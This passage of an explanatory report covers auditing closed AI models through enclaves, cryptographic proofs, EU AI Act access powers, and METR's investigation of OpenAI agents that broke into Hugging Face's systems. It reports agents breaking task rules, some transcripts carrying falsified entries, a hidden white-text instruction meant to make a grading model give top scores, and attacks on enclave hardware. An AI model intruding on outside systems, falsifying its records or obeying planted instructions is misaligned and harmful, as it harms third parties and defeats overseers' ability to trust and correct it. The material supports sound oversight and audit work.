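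Google's pilot faced a harder problem because the code that runs Gemini is also secret, and secret code could copy the auditor's prompts out of the enclave. The design lets a developer hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved public-library functions, none of which can send data over a network. Gemini relied on too many of Google's own functions for this to be practical. AVERI therefore accepted the arrangement knowing that not all the code could be checked.

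Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the inputs include Google's private signing keys. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. An auditor who distrusts Google would therefore have to rely on Google for much of the evidence. The pilot shows that a large developer is willing to load commercial weights alongside an outsider's secret test, but it protects less against a dishonest developer than the full design would.

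The technical report doesn't include the model's scores. AVERI decrypted the replies and its staff evaluated them, so anyone relying on a score from the pilot would also have to trust AVERI's scoring.

### Checking individual grant evaluations

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to individual decisions. In the proposed system, a public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant might suspect that the agency used the wrong rules or changed the score afterwards.

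Before the competition, the agency publishes a signed list of digests for the approved model, rules, prompt template and software. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle containing the digests of the submitted file and the text given to the model, the measurements of the model and rules, the time, and the evaluation. An appeal board can check the measurements against the published list, and the submitted file's digest against the original file, without seeing the weights or rules.

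Applicants have an interest in the result, and one could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to give the maximum score. The agency's software therefore removes invisible content and records anything suspicious before the model reads the proposal. Because this cleaning happens outside the enclave, the appeal board has to repeat it on the original file and check that it gets the same digest.

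The system has no prototype or measurements yet. Even if it works as planned, an agency could approve unfair rules and apply them consistently. Bicakci recommends that an independent body hold the list of approved digests, because an agency that controls the list can decide which set-up counts as correct.

### What a later auditor can repeat

If the developer had used Attestable Audits in March, the public log would contain the model's score of 96% and the digests of the weights and the test. In November, the developer could load the same weights into a new enclave, and the auditor could load the same test. If the new digests matched those in the log, a change in the weights or the test could not be the reason for a score of 91%.

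The later auditor can repeat the test only if the developer kept the weights and someone kept a copy of the test, because the enclave erases its memory when it shuts down. The auditor also needs the enclave's software and hardware that can run it. If the weights or the test are lost, the March attestation is still valid evidence of what happened.

Matching digests don't guarantee matching scores. The prototype's 4-bit model got three different MMLU scores in three set-ups, ranging from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to random sampling. But their paper lists the same random seed for each run, so rounding may also have contributed.

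Two changes to the published record would make repeats more informative. The pseudocode computes a single digest for the questions and scoring code together, so if the code is corrected, no one can confirm from the log that the questions are the same. Separate digests would solve this. The enclave also publishes only a total score, so a reader can't tell which replies changed. It could encrypt the full transcript for the auditor and include the transcript's digest in the attestation.

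An attested score proves which files the enclave tested, but a bad test can still receive a valid attestation. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, for example, every number in the first prime-number test was prime. An enclave would have identified that test correctly, but anyone who saw only the test's digest could not have found the flaw.

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private models on a public leaderboard and published the best one. Enclaves don't prevent this, because whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off before it publishes a poor score. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, so logging these startup attestations too would at least reveal unfinished audits.

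### Trust in the chip maker

An enclave protects against a dishonest computer operator as long as the chip maker doesn't help them. This protection is weaker when one company fills both roles, as Amazon did in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can decide which attestation to trust. Repeating the audit makes a score harder to fake but gives an attacker more chances to steal the weights or the test, because breaking into any one enclave is enough.

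Researchers have published several attacks on such hardware. Some infer secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory. Others disrupt the enclave with false signals, or make the processor treat two memory addresses as the same place. Schnabl and colleagues intend their design to resist attackers with physical access, but encrypting the memory does not stop all of these attacks.

Chip makers have responded with firmware updates, though Bicakci considers them only a partial remedy for attacks that observe timing or power use. The attestation report is bound to the firmware version, so an auditor can reject a chip that lacks an update. NVIDIA also turns off precise timers and performance tracing when its GPUs run in protected mode, because both could leak information.

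The most serious failure for an audit would be the theft of a chip's signing key, which would let the thief attest to any score for any model. An auditor who relies on an old attestation should therefore check whether the chip's manufacturer has since withdrawn the chip's certificate or reported a weakness in its firmware. It is also safer to host the enclave in a neutral data centre than in the developer's own building, where the party under audit has the best opportunity to attack it.

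### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a particular reply, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. But the developer has to see the questions, as with zkLLMPoT.

Cryptographic proofs also take much longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on Llama 2 7B. Proving one run of the model took 388.3 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the same system needs up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens.

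If each of the 1,000 requests in the March test needed one 388-second proof, generating the proofs in sequence would take about four and a half days. The auditor would then spend about 39 minutes checking them. The GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment would take about 17 minutes to produce the replies, and a well-configured GPU enclave should add little to that. The models and hardware differ, so this comparison is approximate.

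More hardware doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes proofs for a 7-billion-parameter model on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. *zkComposer* (2026) found that another system stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads had to wait for data from memory.

The method proposed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* avoids most of this work by checking only selected paths through the network. The developer commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks a path in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also reveals the weights along the path, so a developer who wants to keep every weight secret couldn't use the method in this form.

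## What law and investigators can demand from developers of closed models

An attested audit can take place only if the developer agrees to load its weights. If it refuses, an outside auditor can test only the public service. The European Union's AI Act can compel developers to provide more. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the chat model in the invented dispute. The table shows the duties that could help someone repeat an audit.

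| Provision | What the provider must keep or supply | Does it cover weights or training data? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | No, only a description | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Event logs of a high-risk system, for at least six months | No, only a log | Same dates |
| Article 18 | Documents about a high-risk system, for ten years | No | Same dates |
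| Article 53 and Annex XI | Up-to-date technical documentation of a general-purpose model | No, only a description | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 92 | Access to a general-purpose model when the European Commission demands it | Weights, if they still exist | Detailed rules in force since 10 August 2026 |

### Documents and logs for high-risk systems

A provider must prepare technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires this documentation to contain at least the elements in Annex IV, though smaller firms may use a simplified form. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV* begins with a general description of the system. Later items include the training data's origin and main characteristics, the test procedures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

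A signed test report would help in a dispute like the one over refusal rates, because it would establish what the developer claimed in March and who vouched for it. An auditor could not use it to rerun the test, since the developer has to describe the model and data but doesn't have to hand them over.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep five kinds of record for ten years after the system goes on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists them as the technical documentation, the documentation of the provider's quality management, any changes approved by notified bodies (the organisations that certify products), those bodies' decisions, and the provider's declaration that the system complies with EU law. The list doesn't include the weights, the training data or the test set.

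The system must also log events automatically while it is in use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these logs must be kept for at least six months. Article 12 defines the events by their purpose, such as identifying risks, so a log need not contain every input and output.

The two retention periods can leave a gap in the evidence. Suppose a provider starts selling recruitment software in January 2028, and the software rejects an applicant in February. If she complains in November, the provider may have deleted the log of her case in August, although it must keep the technical documentation until 2038. An investigator could then read how the software was supposed to work but might be unable to establish what it did with her application.

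None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments were published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

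### The Commission's power to test a general-purpose model

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give the documentation to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the required details, including the model's architecture, the type and origin of its training data, and the computing power used. Like Annex IV, it requires descriptions, so a provider can comply without keeping a copy of the weights.

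*Article 92* also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates as in force from 10 August 2026. The Commission may ask for any of the following:

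- access through an API;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The list is not exhaustive. It doesn't mention training data, though employee-level access might include it. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds to keep slow access from obstructing it.

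These powers would meet most of an auditor's needs in the invented dispute. With the March weights, source code and serving infrastructure, the Commission's testers could rerun the 1,000 requests under nearly the original conditions. They would still need the test set, the scoring code and the judge model. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers, so an ordinary auditor or customer would have to persuade the Commission to act.

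The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access. This keeps the test questions private, but the testers must then keep complete records themselves, because the provider won't have a copy if someone later disputes the result.

If the evaluation leads to a proposed fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond in writing. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file without redactions, but not the Commission's internal documents. To challenge a test score properly, those experts would want to rerun the test, so an honest provider has its own reason to keep the version the Commission tested.

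A provider that expects a bad result has the opposite incentive, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to keep weights in case the Commission asks for them. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Formal steps such as a request for access restart the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. Developers can retire commercial models much sooner. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 4.1 after a year. It has promised to preserve the weights, but that promise is a company policy that it could change.

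Deleting weights after receiving a request would presumably count as a failure to provide access, which the Commission can punish. If the provider had already deleted them for ordinary business reasons, the Commission would have only the documentation. Requiring providers to keep the weights of each released version for as long as the Commission can impose a fine would close this gap. Storing the weights would cost far less than continuing to offer the model to customers, although each stored copy could be stolen.

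### Audit laws in US states

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors. A registry can help a customer find out who an auditor is, but registration would not by itself entitle an auditor to access any particular model.

Annual audits make it more important to keep old versions. If a model passes its audit in 2028 and the next version fails in 2029, the second auditor may have used a harder test, or the model may have become less safe. Running the 2029 test on the 2028 version would show which, but only if the developer still has that version and must let the auditor use it. It therefore matters whether a state audit law also requires preserving the audited version and recording the test in enough detail for someone else to run it.

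### Six days of access at OpenAI

Investigators can also get access by agreement. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access in unusual detail.

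The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for six days in total. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators' main evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which were already in the first set. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

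METR expanded and revised its report significantly because of the extra material. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its conclusions would have been based on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

They checked how complete the final set was by picking 100 messages at random from the archive and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The check depends on the archive, which OpenAI collected on 20 July, a week after the period under study. METR considers it unlikely that anyone or anything had materially altered the archive by then, but could not rule it out.

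METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked them against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Digests computed as the records were written, and stored where the agents could not reach them, would have made later changes much easier to detect, but would not have helped with entries that were false when the system recorded them.

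### Who chose the questions and who read the evidence

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, perhaps because almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and worked together. They left out other subjects, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident.

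OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR did see the material before OpenAI removed it.

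Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The reading agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the reading agents were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

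Someone could test this by giving the same transcripts to another company's model and comparing the findings. That would re-evaluate the evidence instead of the model, and it has similar requirements: OpenAI would have to keep the transcripts unchanged and let a second team read them.

### The model that investigators could not run

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The investigators could not send it any prompts, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

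OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with METR, that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had locked down the weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. These steps restricted access to the weights without destroying them, so the model can still be tested later if OpenAI allows it.

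Transcripts are the best evidence of what the agents did in July, but weak evidence of what the model would do in other circumstances. One of the seven questions, which OpenAI had asked METR to add, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that the agents' discussions were overwhelmingly about the hardest tasks. This suggests impossible tasks played a part, but hard tasks may differ from easy ones in other ways.

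With access to the model, the investigators could have given one group of isolated agents only solvable tasks and another group only impossible ones, kept everything else the same, and compared how often each group broke the rules. The table gives other examples of what they might have tested.

| Question | Evidence from the records | What running the exact model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Was one agent's decision typical? | The decision it made once | How often the model makes the same choice from the same starting point |
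| Did the instructions matter? | Behaviour under the instructions used | Behaviour under clearer or stricter instructions |
| Would the model do something worse? | Only what happened in July | Its choices in simulated situations with higher stakes |
| Did an explanation in the chain of thought reflect the real cause? | The explanation itself | Whether behaviour changes when the stated reason no longer applies |

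To answer the first question, investigators could give the model a transcript that ends just before a decision and have it continue from there many times. The transcript would serve as a starting point, as a checkpoint does when an auditor replays a training step. It would have to be complete and accurate, because a missing or false entry could change what the model does next.

Repeated runs also let an investigator put an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs in 1% of independent runs, the chance of never seeing it in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An investigator who saw no cases in 300 runs could therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% under those conditions. Transcripts from July, however many there were, could not support such a statement about conditions that the agents never faced.

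The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing it is not a substitute for testing the internal model, which was the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits seem relevant to what happened.

Even the exact model could not have recreated the incident. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages over several days, and each agent's next action could depend on which messages it had read and in what order. A different word from one agent early on could have changed the later conversation. The agents also used shared software and outside websites that have since changed. A new run would show how such a group can behave, but investigators would still need the original records to establish which agent did what in July.

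### How much access should investigators get?

OpenAI had good reasons to restrict access to the model in July. The model had just been involved in a serious breach, and the company was still rebuilding the research systems the model had run on. Letting outsiders run it in those weeks could have led to another incident. Anyone who stole a copy would also have a capable hacking tool.

Trade secrets are another concern. OpenAI withheld figures about the transcripts and some details of how it had trained and used the model, on the grounds that they were intellectual property. A rival could learn from such details, and long passages of a model's reasoning can help another company train its own. Overly demanding terms may also make developers less willing to invite investigators. METR shares this worry and acknowledges that the worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands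 by its conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for supplying so much data and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The case for wider access is that investigators can't easily pursue a finding the company doesn't want pursued when the company controls the dates, the questions, the data and permission to publish. METR's finished report was better than its early drafts because OpenAI chose to supply more records, but another company might have stopped supplying them after the first two days.

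Security is also a weaker reason to refuse supervised tests than to refuse to hand over the weights. Once its new environment was ready, OpenAI could run the investigators' prompts on a machine without a network connection and return the full replies. If the investigators wanted to keep their prompts secret, an enclave could hide the prompts from OpenAI and the weights from the investigators. A delay of a few weeks would be easier to justify than a permanent refusal, if OpenAI kept the weights in the meantime and published their digest.

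The Commission's rules would make it harder for a provider to refuse access. They let the Commission request more access than the provider's employees have, so the provider could not reject a request just because its own researchers had lost access. The Commission also sets the scope and chooses the experts. It must consider any contracts between an expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must protect the provider's secrets.

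But those rules might not have reached the internal model. The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a lawyer might argue that the agents' contact with outside systems made this such a test. OpenAI could reply that it had meant to keep the test isolated. The Commission would have clearer authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, but that model ran only about one in twenty of the agents.
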